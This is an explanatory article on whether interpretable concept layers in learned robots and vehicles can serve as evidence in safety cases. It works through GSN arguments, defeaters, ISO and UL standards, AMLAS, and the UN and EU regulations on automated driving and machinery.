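# Interpretable intermediate representations as evidence in safety cases for learned robots

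## What a safety case is and what a concept layer is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear, defence and medical systems, among others. They are harder to write for robots and vehicles that learn their behaviour from data, because nobody can tell from the code what these machines will do. Some of these machines contain, or could contain, a concept layer, which is an intermediate output between sensing and action that represents properties with human-readable names, such as "person within reach". These outputs seem useful as evidence for a safety case, but how useful they are depends on how well they match the world and whether the machine acts on them.

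A robot arm in a warehouse might lift boxes from a pallet onto a conveyor, controlled by a trained neural network that turns camera images into motor commands and also outputs a status line. Suppose the status line reads "person within reach: no" and the arm swings towards the pallet. An assessor can't conclude from that line alone that nobody was near the arm, or that the arm moved because nobody was there. The network may have failed to detect somebody, or the status line may come from a part of the network that has no influence on the motors.

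### A safety case for the arm

*Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) builds a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system. Evidence can be a test result, a design document, a formal analysis or a record of past use, and the argument is the reasoning that links it to the claim. A top claim such as "the arm is safe" is too vague for any test to support or refute, so the writer of the case breaks it into narrower claims until each one can be checked directly against evidence.

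Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a diagram language for such arguments. In the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a claim becomes a goal and sits in a rectangle, and a circle, called a solution, points to an item of evidence. Parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how smaller goals add up to a larger one, and other shapes hold context and assumptions. Four boxes will do for the arm:

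| Box | Shape and place | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | Rectangle | The arm does not start a movement while a person is within reach. |
| Detection goal | Rectangle under the top goal | The network reports "yes" whenever a person is within reach. |
| Response goal | Rectangle under the top goal | The arm stays still whenever the network reports "yes". |
| Solution | Circle under the detection goal | Log of 2,000 test pictures with a person within reach |

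If the detection goal and the response goal both hold, the top goal almost follows. The report must also be recent, because a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 16 centimetres in a tenth of a second. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, would have the writer add this condition as a side claim with its own evidence, so that the smaller claims entail the larger one rather than merely suggest it. The writer would use a context box to define "within reach" in metres and specify the lighting and clothing for which the claim holds.

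The response goal has no support yet, so it should carry the hollow diamond that GSN uses to mark an undeveloped goal. The Safety-Critical Systems Club states explicitly that the notation records an argument and does not make it true.

Much of an assessor's work is looking for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, an inference or an item of evidence in the safety case might be wrong. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone that can fly safely in the current wind, unless it meets wind shear or turbulence higher up. Similarly, the arm's network reports "yes" whenever a person is within reach, unless the person is kneeling behind the pallet. Writers of safety cases can begin their search with Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems with learned components and list common sources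 of doubt, such as a hazard that the case leaves out or tests that cover too little.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. One picture of a kneeling worker for which the network reports "no" would rebut the detection goal. An undercutting defeater only removes the claim's support. To adapt an example of theirs, suppose that all 2,000 test pictures went through the previous version of the network. The log is accurate but is poor evidence about the version now running on the arm. In GSN, a reviewer draws a dashed arrow from the challenge to its target and a cross over each element that is defeated. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that it is easy to pick the wrong target. Here the log is valid, so the arrow should point to the line joining the log to the detection goal.

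### Learned policies and ordinary software evidence

The arm's network is a learned policy, a function from sensor data to actions whose numerical parameters, called weights, are set by training. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a fixed curve called an activation function. Training compares the network's output with the desired action over many examples and adjusts the weights a little each time to shrink the difference, without anyone writing a rule about people.

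Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, studied a driving policy small enough to analyse mathematically. It took in 84 numbers describing the car's own speed, the nearest vehicles and the road, and produced a probability distribution over sideways velocity and forward acceleration. The policy was required never to suggest a large leftward velocity while another vehicle was on the left. Cheng and colleagues trained networks of several sizes and calculated the highest leftward velocity each could suggest in that situation. The maximum was 0.47 metres per second for one network and 2.11 for another. For the largest, the solver ran out of time before finding the maximum, but it proved in about three hours that the value never exceeds 3 metres per second. The networks had quite different safety properties even though they were trained on the same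 data, and reading the code would not have revealed this.

In ordinary safety-critical software, engineers trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it. If a robot arm were required to stop for people, a reviewer could check the function, comparison and threshold that make it stop. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, observe that a neural network's code is not comparable to classical code, and that people typically need networks for tasks whose requirements they cannot spell out in low-level terms. Engineers therefore lack both the detailed requirements and the classical code that a trace would connect.

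Code review has a related weakness. The code that runs a network is mostly multiplication and addition, and it would look the same for an arm that stops for people and an arm that does not, because the difference is in the weights. Writing about aircraft software in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) say that the weights are at least as important as the code and cannot be directly understood by mathematical means. Review is still useful for everything around the weights. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues analysed YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, and found memory leaks and missing checks that could cause the program to load wrong but plausible weights.

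Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Low coverage can mean that some branch has never run. Nearly everything in a neural network runs on every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore give 100% coverage. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition in a branching decision can change the outcome by itself. Cheng and colleagues found that satisfying this measure for a neural network is either trivial or infeasible, depending on the activation function. A network with a smooth activation function has no branches, so one test is enough. With the common ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, every neuron is a branch. A network of 240 such neurons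 has up to 2^240 combinations of branches, far too many to test.

Aviation engineers have not settled on a replacement. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify learned components and recommends new standards for them.

### The semantic gap

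Even an assessor who could read the weights would need a specification to compare them with. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its explicit specification says. For a learned component, the training labels are part of that specification. Suppose the warehouse operator intends that the arm never hit anybody, but the labellers were instructed to mark a training picture "yes" if a person's torso is inside the yellow floor line. If someone reaches in from behind a rack with their torso outside the line, the arm could hit their forearm, but the label is "no". A network that reproduces every label will also report "no".

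Burton and colleagues trace the gap to the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. In their view, training a network on examples only moves the difficulty from writing a specification to showing that the learned behaviour meets the intent, even if the network picks up what nobody managed to specify. They describe a network that puts the probability of a pedestrian at 83% in one video frame and 26% in the next, where it gives 67% for a road sign, although a human sees no difference between the frames.

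Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, also apply the term to the difference between the labels and what a model has learned from them. This should be kept separate from the difference between intentions and labels, because a test set with the same kind of labels can reveal only the network's departures from those labels. It would count "no" for the forearm as correct, even though that label departs from the intention.

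### The concept layer in two steps

A concept is a property with a human-readable name and a checkable truth value. In the simplest design with a concept layer, a concept predictor g maps the input x to a list of concept values c, then a decision part f maps c to the output y. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write the whole system as f(g(x)) in *Concept Bottleneck Models*.

For the arm, let x be one colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels, or 921,600 numbers. Let c contain two numbers between 0 and 1, c1 for "person within reach" and c2 for "box in view". The decision part computes y = c2 − 3 × c1 and starts a movement if y is above zero. The status line shows "yes" if c1 is 0.5 or more. For a picture of the cell with nobody in it, g might give c1 = 0.05 and c2 = 0.92. Then y = 0.92 − 0.15 = 0.77, the status line shows "no" and the arm moves. When somebody walks up, c1 rises to 0.90, y falls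 to 0.92 − 2.70 = −1.78, and the arm stays still.

The advantage of this small system for the safety case is that the response goal follows by arithmetic, provided that the motors obey y and that y depends only on c. Whenever the line reads "yes", c1 is at least 0.5, and c2 can never exceed 1, so y is at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the arm does not start. The detection goal is as hard as before, because g still turns 921,600 numbers into two using weights that nobody can read. Real decision parts are larger than this one, though not always by much. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer to identify birds and a small three-layer network to grade knee x-rays.

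Koh and colleagues trace the idea of predicting named attributes before the final output to 2009 work on faces and animals. Ordinary networks soon became more accurate than those early models. Their 2020 paper revived the idea as the concept bottleneck model, one of several kinds of concept layer. In safety research, Cheng and colleagues suggested in 2017 that engineers link individual neurons to the conditions that activate them, as a substitute for tracing requirements to code. In 2020, Gesina Schwalbe and Martin Schels proposed a role for concepts in automotive safety arguments.

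### Readable, correct and causal outputs

The assessor's two hasty conclusions about the arm both come from assuming that a readable output is also correct or causal. An output is readable if people understand its name, and a designer can achieve that just by choosing the name. It is correct if its value matches the world. It is causal if a different value would have changed what the arm did. An output can have any of these properties without the others.

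Koh and colleagues measure concept accuracy by comparing the predicted concepts with the labelled ones, and task accuracy by comparing the final output with its label. The two can differ widely. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour, their bottleneck models got about 3% of the attributes wrong on average and misidentified the species in 20% to 24% of cases. A predicted attribute can also count as correct without matching what the photograph shows. Because the original labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the attributes that the majority had. If most crows in the data have black wings, then "black wings" counts as correct for every crow, including one whose wings are out of the picture.

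A network can also score well by relying on the wrong part of the input. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) used interpretability methods to examine trained bottleneck models and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. The arm's network might, for example, respond to the ceiling lights, which are on whenever people are at work. It would then do well on the test pictures but miss an electrician who comes in after a power cut.

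Whether a report is causal depends on how the designer connects the parts of the network. In a bottleneck, the picture can influence the output only through c. Koh and colleagues contrast this with a multi-task network, which computes the concepts and the output separately from the same input. Overwriting a reported concept in such a network doesn't change the output. A network can also feed both the concepts and the picture into its decision part. The picture's direct route to the output is then a side channel, so an assessor who changes one concept can't be sure of having changed all the information about it that the decision part receives.

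A developer who chose a model by accuracy alone could pick the multi-task network, whose reports have no effect. On the bird photographs, it had the lowest error of all the models that Koh and colleagues compared, 16.2% against 19.9% for the best bottleneck. On the x-rays, the best bottlenecks had slightly lower error.

Ordinary logs are weak evidence on this point. Suppose the arm has a multi-task network, and the part that drives the motors has learned to avoid people from the same pictures as the part that writes the status line. The arm will then hold still on "yes" and move on "no" almost every time, just as a bottleneck would. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that evidence must discriminate between a claim and its negation, and they cite a measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim for this. With H for the claim and E for the evidence, it is

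(P(E | H) − P(E | not H)) / (P(E | H) + P(E | not H)).

Let H be the claim that the report controls the movement, and E a month of logs in which the arm never moved on a "yes". The probability of E is 1 if H is true, and might be 0.9 if H is false but the two parts of the network nearly always agree. The measure is 0.1 / 1.9, or about 0.05, so the logs barely support H. Suppose an engineer takes 50 pictures of an empty cell, overwrites c1 with 1 in each, and the arm stays still every time. If the probability of that result is 0.98 when H is true and 0.01 when H is false, the measure is 0.97 / 0.99, or about 0.98. These probabilities are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to figures. But the two measures differ so much that the experiment would still be stronger evidence than the logs even if the guesses were well off.

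## What safety-case standards and methods ask of a learned component

If an engineer overwrites a concept in the arm's network and the arm stays still, that result is good evidence, but it must support a claim in the safety case. Standards and published methods largely determine which claims an assessor expects and which records should support them. None of the main standards or methods requires a concept layer, though several have places where its results would fit.

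### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers systematic mistakes in hardware and software as well as random hardware faults, such as a memory cell flipping from 0 to 1 and preventing a car from braking for a pedestrian. Under the 2018 edition, developers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. The rating determines how strict the evidence must be. An assessor expects traced requirements, calculated hardware failure rates, design reviews and records of test coverage, along with a safety case that connects them.

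A learned component needs all of these methods, but like code review, they mostly cover what surrounds the weights. Burton (2022) explains in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that such methods do little against errors caused by the limits of the trained model. ISO 26262 does not require that model to be interpretable. A developer could still use a concept layer as a cross-check, for example by comparing its output "pedestrian ahead: no" with readings from an independent radar.

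If the computer works perfectly and the car still misses a pedestrian who is carrying an umbrella, nothing has broken. ISO 21448 covers these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". The umbrella is a triggering condition, which exposes an insufficiency in the function. Developers have to look for triggering conditions, make the known ones safe and keep the unknown ones few. They also set an acceptance criterion for each safety goal, such as a tolerable accident rate, and validation targets for the tests that support it. Burton writes the acceptance criterion as a condition on the model M:

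P(G(i, M(i)) | A(i)) ≥ AC.

Here i is an input and G is the guarantee the output must meet. A(i) means that the input satisfies the assumptions about the system's technical context and its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is meant to operate. AC is the lowest acceptable probability. The probability weights each input by how often it occurs in operation. Nobody knows these frequencies exactly, so developers use the failure rate in a test set instead.

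That substitution can mislead. Suppose 1,900 of the arm's 2,000 test pictures show a person standing and 100 show a person kneeling, and the network misses none of the standing people and 10 of the kneeling ones. The measured failure rate is 10 / 2,000, or 0.5%. If people near the pallet kneel a fifth of the time, the rate in operation will be about 0.2 × 10%, or 2%. An engineer can make this correction if the test pictures are labelled by posture, even if the network doesn't output a posture concept. Such an output could later show how often people kneel near the arm, but only if it works on kneeling people, and this network misses some of them.

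ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. Not every project needs all three. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a component that estimates battery charge, because the component has no complex sensors. A system that detects people with a camera would also need ISO 21448.

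ISO states in the introduction that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements. Each project therefore writes its own assurance argument. The evidence includes safety requirements for the AI system, records of how the team specified and checked its datasets, test results, an analysis of errors and their causes, and plans for monitoring after release. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the lifecycle begins with the argument and the requirements, followed by data and training. A team that wants to rely on a concept layer should therefore make that decision before training. It also needs its own hazard analysis to justify its choice of concepts, because hazard analysis is outside the ISO document's scope.

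ISO/PAS 8800 seems to suggest interpretability rather than require it, though this depends partly on how one reads it. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi (2026) searched the three ISO documents and the AMLAS method for demands for explanation and graded each as hard, soft or a gap. In this reading, Annex D of ISO/PAS 8800 makes explainability a safety-related property, and the mandatory safety analysis rests on a causal model of errors. But the annex is informative, so developers don't have to follow it, and Priyadershi acknowledges that the standards describe outcomes without prescribing methods. A developer could look for causes by altering the network's inputs and observing its outputs, without any concept layer.

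Teams that do adopt explainability as a requirement need a way to tell whether they have met it. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) lists "lack of explainability" among the concerns a safety case should address, and proposes breaking each concern down into requirements that are either met or not. For the arm, one such requirement might be that the arm stays still in all 50 test pictures when an engineer overwrites the value of "person within reach" with "yes".

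ISO/PAS 8800 covers newer kinds of model less well. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) sketches a safety argument for a large language model in a vehicle and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for this purpose. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, lists the proposal for a second part of ISO/PAS 8800 as abandoned in March 2026, so a second part won't fill the gap soon.

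UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, and its third edition appeared in 2023. It makes the safety case the main object of assessment. The writer works through long lists of topics and known pitfalls, and either addresses each one or explains why it doesn't apply. An independent assessor checks the result. The standard doesn't set a pass mark for safety or require any particular technology, so a concept layer is optional. A writer who relies on one has to defend it like any other part of the case, including with field measurements. For the arm, one such measurement could be how often a supervisor sees somebody within reach while the status line reads "no".

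### Industrial, mobile and humanoid robots

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. ISO revised both parts in 2025. Part 1 covers robots, and Part 2 covers the applications and cells built around them. Part 2 now includes the guidance on contact force and pressure that used to be in a separate document on collaborative robots. An assessor expects a risk assessment and proof that each safety function works, such as stopping the arm when somebody enters the cell, but the standard contains no requirement for interpretability.

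The required reliability of a safety function is usually expressed as a performance level from ISO 13849-1. The levels run from a to e, and each corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. Level d, which is common for robots, corresponds to between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million hours. Designers calculate the failure rate from component lifetimes, redundancy and the share of failures that diagnostics catch. They must also control systematic mistakes, including those in software.

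A learned detector falls far short of such figures. If people come within the arm's reach six times an hour and the network misses one approach in 1,000, it fails 0.006 times an hour, which is 6,000 times the upper limit for level d. To meet that limit, the network could miss no more than one approach in 6 million, and a log of 2,000 pictures is too small to establish such a low miss rate. This is a comparison of scale and not a compliance calculation, because performance levels weren't designed to grade a classifier's mistakes.

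The usual solution is to leave the stop to conventional equipment, such as a safety-rated laser scanner. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (iTeh Standards, 2024), the catalogue entry for the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists three arrangements: AI can carry out a safety function, conventional safety functions can guard equipment that AI controls, or developers can use AI as a design tool. The scanner is an example of the second. With a scanner guarding the arm, the top goal no longer depends on the network detecting people. The concept layer might reduce the number of emergency stops, but the safety case wouldn't need it.

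TR 5469 discusses transparency and explainability as properties that affect risk, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series of technical specifications should add some, since Genorma's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists the first part's title as "Requirements". The third part, on examples, was still a committee draft when voting closed in April 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

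The scanner solution works less well for a humanoid, because a robot that balances actively may fall over when the power goes off. Its safety may therefore depend on software that keeps running and makes good decisions. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was a committee draft in mid-2026. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, which suggests publication around mid-2028. The revised service-robot standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was further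 along, in its approval phase.

The Robot Report notes that an IEEE study group on humanoids mentions "interpretable behavior", but as part of interaction with people. The phrase seems to mean movements that bystanders can follow, which a robot could have without any readable internal concepts. ISO's first standard for legged robots is about performance, and 吴 (2026), in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, describes its tests on stairs, slopes and obstacles and its tests of perception and decision-making.

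China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. According to the newspaper 北京日报 (*从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”*, 2026), they recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people and require at least 95% accuracy when the planning part of the robot extracts and combines information. The accuracy requirement is the closest these robot documents come to a pass mark for a concept layer. It would be a poor test for rare events if developers simply counted correct answers, because a network that always outputs "no" would be 98% accurate when somebody is within reach in 2% of pictures.

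### AMLAS, stage by stage

The standards leave much of the argument to whoever writes the safety case. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides AMLAS into six stages, each with a list of documents to produce and a GSN pattern to fill in. The paper's example is a camera system that detects stop signs.

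In the first stage, scoping, the team describes the component, the system around it and the environment, then assigns safety requirements to the component without assuming any particular technology. Paterson and colleagues require a stop-sign detector to find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, to report a non-existent sign in less than 1% of frames, and to place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The description can include a concept layer, but the layer supplies no evidence at this stage.

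A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds, which is 58 frames at ten frames a second. The 95% figure allows the detector to miss the sign in about three of them. Three scattered misses are harmless because the decision part combines many frames. But if the team pools the frames from all signs, a detector that never detects one sign in twenty can also reach 95%. A separate limit on successive errors, which Burton mentions as a possible requirement, would rule this out.

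In the requirements stage, the team turns these statements into measures that suit a learned model. Paterson and colleagues ask for a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. A detector can meet this measure and still fail the original requirement. One that finds 92% of signs without a false alarm, and never finds the rest, would score 0.92 and pass, although the original requirement was 95%. Paterson and colleagues therefore want a justification, through expert review or simulation, that the new requirements preserve the old ones. A concept layer could help, because a warehouse supervisor can judge a limit on missed "person within reach" reports more easily than a limit on mean average precision.

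The data stage covers relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. In the example, the pictures come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't have. For completeness, it needs samples of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. With four levels for each of the first three and three for each of the others, there are up to 1,728 combinations. Concept labels would let the team count what its data contain, but they would also add combinations. Five yes-or-no concepts would raise the total to as many as 55,296, so the team has to choose which ones matter for safety.

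During model learning, developers test candidate models on internal data and record their choices in a log, including any decision to use a concept bottleneck. Paterson and colleagues treat interpretability as one of several wider design aims, and they want evidence that pursuing such aims doesn't compromise the safety requirements. If a concept bottleneck makes more errors than an ordinary network, as happened on Koh and colleagues' bird photographs, the developers therefore have to explain in the log why the model still meets the safety requirements.

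The verification stage offers the most opportunities to use concept results. The people who gather the verification data work independently of the developers and look for difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. They can report misses for each concept under each condition. Formal proof is also possible at this stage, though it doesn't yet scale to many industrial networks. For the arm's small bottleneck, arithmetic is already enough to settle the response goal, so testing can focus on the detection goal.

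In the deployment stage, the team checks that the model still works on the final hardware and in use. In the example, the car's computer stores the weights at lower precision, so the team repeats its verification there. A small shift could move a concept's value from 0.51 to 0.49 and turn a "yes" into a "no". The team continues monitoring after release, and could monitor concept values. It should also revisit its list of hazards. Users of a prostate cancer system assured with AMLAS found a hazard that the designers had not foreseen, in which the system gave a correct positive diagnosis but an incomplete map of the tissue.

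AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning in perception and prediction. A vision-language-action model (VLA), a single network that turns camera images and a language instruction into robot actions, is outside that main scope. One group has applied AMLAS to a reinforcement learning system that recommends sepsis treatments, but Paterson and colleagues leave proper support for such methods to future work.

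### Burton and Herd's argument for a learned function

AMLAS follows the order of development. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, organise the argument by sources of error instead. Their top goal is that the function meets its safety requirements under stated assumptions, for instance that it locates hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres with an acceptable failure rate. Five goals support it:

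- The specification is complete and consistent enough to keep the remaining risk acceptable.
- The data represent the conditions of use and have accurate labels.
- The design is capable of meeting the requirements, and other parts of the system limit the effect of known weaknesses.
- Tests and analyses show that the trained model performs well enough.
- In operation, people and technical measures detect new problems and deal with them.

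Burton and Herd address interpretability under design. They want a model that is interpretable by design only if the safety case needs interpretability to reach sufficient confidence. This favours a bottleneck over a probe, which is a small classifier trained afterwards to read a concept from a network's internal activity. A writer who can reach the same confidence through testing does not need an interpretable model.

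Burton and Herd also give a reason to specify fewer concepts. Nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like, so they suggest requiring the system to detect all obstacles, human or not. For the arm, "anything within reach" would be easier to specify than "person within reach" and would cover the worker kneeling behind the pallet, but the arm would also stop for the boxes it is supposed to lift. A concept layer is worth including in the specification when the machine has to treat people and objects differently. Costa de Araujo and colleagues later used this five-part structure for a traffic sign recogniser.

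| Document | Evidence expected | Interpretability | Possible place for concept-layer results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | Hazard ratings, traced requirements, hardware failure rates, reviews, test coverage | Absent | Cross-check against an independent sensor |
| ISO 21448:2022 | Triggering conditions, acceptance criteria, validation results | Not required, but useful for finding causes | Failure rates for each concept and condition |
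| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Project-specific argument with requirements, data records, tests, error analysis and monitoring | Suggested | Requirements, tests and analysis of errors |
| UL 4600 | Full safety case, independent assessment, field measurements | Optional | Support for a claim, with checks in the field |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Risk assessment, validated safety functions | Absent | Supplementary information alongside a conventional stop |
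| ISO 13849-1 | Failure rate, redundancy, diagnostics, control of systematic mistakes | Absent | None in the failure-rate calculation |
| ISO/CD 25785-1 (draft) | Safety requirements for self-balancing industrial robots, not yet final | Not settled | Depends on the final text |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and draft TS 22440 | Methods for AI inside, or guarded by, safety functions | Discussed in TR 5469 without a requirement | Analysis of an AI component that carries out a safety function |
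| AMLAS | Documents from six stages, from scoping to deployment | A design aim that must not compromise safety | Requirements, data labels, development log, verification results, monitoring |
| Burton and Herd | Support for goals on specification, data, design, performance and operation | Needed if confidence depends on it | Any of the five goals, most directly design and performance |

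## How regulators treat learned components and explanations

Standards describe the evidence assessors usually expect, but the law determines whether a manufacturer may sell a vehicle or robot. The new UN rules for automated driving mostly regulate how a vehicle behaves and let the manufacturer choose the evidence. European proposals for aviation and European laws on machinery and AI also call for some explanations, mainly for the people who develop, approve or use a system, but neither they nor the UN rules require a concept layer.

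| Rules | Who has to show what | Who judges it | Explanation of the model's inner workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Manufacturer: safety case and safety management system | Type approval authority | Optional evidence |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Manufacturer: safety case and safety management system | Depends on the country | Optional evidence |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Manufacturer: safety concept, safety management, tests | Type approval authority | Optional evidence |
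| US federal vehicle standards | Manufacturer: compliance with each standard | The manufacturer itself | Absent |
| Proposed EU aviation rules | Applicant: assurance of the AI, including explainability | Aviation authority | Expected where developers, authorities or operators need it |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer: compliance with safety requirements | Independent body, for some learned safety functions | Operators should understand planned actions |
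| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider: transparency and human oversight, among other duties | Provider or independent body | Users must be able to interpret the output |

### The UN rules on automated driving

WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted two parallel texts on 24 June 2026. Both cover systems that perform the whole driving task within their operational design domain (ODD), including those that may ask a person to take over. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries with type approval, where an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a different treaty, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech (2026) explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, while a Global Technical Regulation is a template that each country can choose to implement.

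Regulation 185 is not in force yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that it would take effect in about a month, but the United Nations treaty notice (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

Both texts centre on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The requirements are broad. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft GTR, quotes one as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS stands for automated driving system. The draft sets no numerical pass marks and requires no specific technology. The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver.

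Under UN Regulation 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping, the evidence a manufacturer needs depends on whether a requirement has a metric. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) points out that the regulation's minimum following distance gives a pass or fail in every test. The regulation's general requirements have no metric, so the manufacturer has to demonstrate how the vehicle responds in relevant scenarios and support the argument with numbers.

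Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car brakes in time when a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, and the car stops in all 40 runs on a test track. Even if the runs are a fair sample of such situations, they only rule out failure rates above about 7% with 95% confidence. If the car has a concept bottleneck, engineers could also show that its "pedestrian ahead" value rose before each stop, and that the car stops whenever they set that value to "yes". This would be a reason to expect braking in other scenes where the car detects the pedestrian, but it would not show how often detection fails.

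The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, which is its set of procedures and responsibilities for safety from development to use on the road. Sidley describes periodic internal and external audits of this system. An auditor examines the organisation more than the network, but a concept layer gives the organisation more to manage. For example, if labellers start counting people on scooters as pedestrians, the concept "pedestrian ahead" changes meaning but keeps its name. The auditor could ask who approved the new labelling instruction and which tests the team then repeated.

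Tests must also be credible. Manufacturers can use simulation alongside track and road tests, but they have to understand where the simulation is reliable. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), an amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, would require them to document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain. This matters for concepts because a network may detect computer-generated pedestrians more reliably than real ones. If it detects 99 of 100 pedestrians in simulation and 93 of 100 in matching road recordings, the simulation understates the miss rate by a factor of seven.

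After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Much of this monitoring doesn't require looking inside the network. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an index of UN vehicle documents, summarises European Commission research on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. An authority can calculate either measure without knowing anything about the network's concepts.

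The vehicle must also carry a data storage system for automated driving. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains that an ordinary event data recorder may not start when a car hits a pedestrian, because the impact is too light. The new system covers more kinds of event, and its records include the operator's inputs, the surroundings, and system faults. A manufacturer could keep concept values alongside these records to help investigators after an incident.

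### What the UN rules leave open about AI

In December 2025, CLEPA and OICA, the industry associations for suppliers and carmakers, proposed a clarification of the draft GTR's statement on the use of artificial intelligence (*ADS*, 2025). A separate UN working group is doing more detailed work on AI. According to its founding proposal, UNECE's *AI*, the group was needed because manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performs safety-critical functions, and the authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how these had been developed.

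By April 2026, the group had a draft catalogue of 23 risks, arranged by stage of development and use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the risks include "blackbox behaviour", deliberately corrupted training data, insufficient test coverage and conditions that change after training. For each risk, the catalogue lists standards or laws that might help, such as ISO/PAS 8800. But it is only a reference document. An authority could use it to ask how a manufacturer deals with black-box behaviour, and the manufacturer could reply with a concept layer, more testing or an independent safety system.

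The group also addresses learning after sale. In the text that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, regulated safety systems do not learn on the road. Retraining produces a new version, which needs new verification, validation and assessment before the manufacturer distributes it as a controlled software update. The manufacturer would also have to repeat its concept tests, because retraining could make a bottleneck worse at detecting kneeling people even if its structure stays the same.

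Repeating the whole assessment for each update would be slow. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" that would regulate the manufacturer's processes for data, training, testing and changes instead of adding technical requirements for AI. GlobalAutoRegs notes that one aim is to avoid re-approval of model updates. The authority would then rely more on the manufacturer to notice when an update had changed a concept. The manufacturer's process would naturally include a fixed set of concept tests that every new version must pass.

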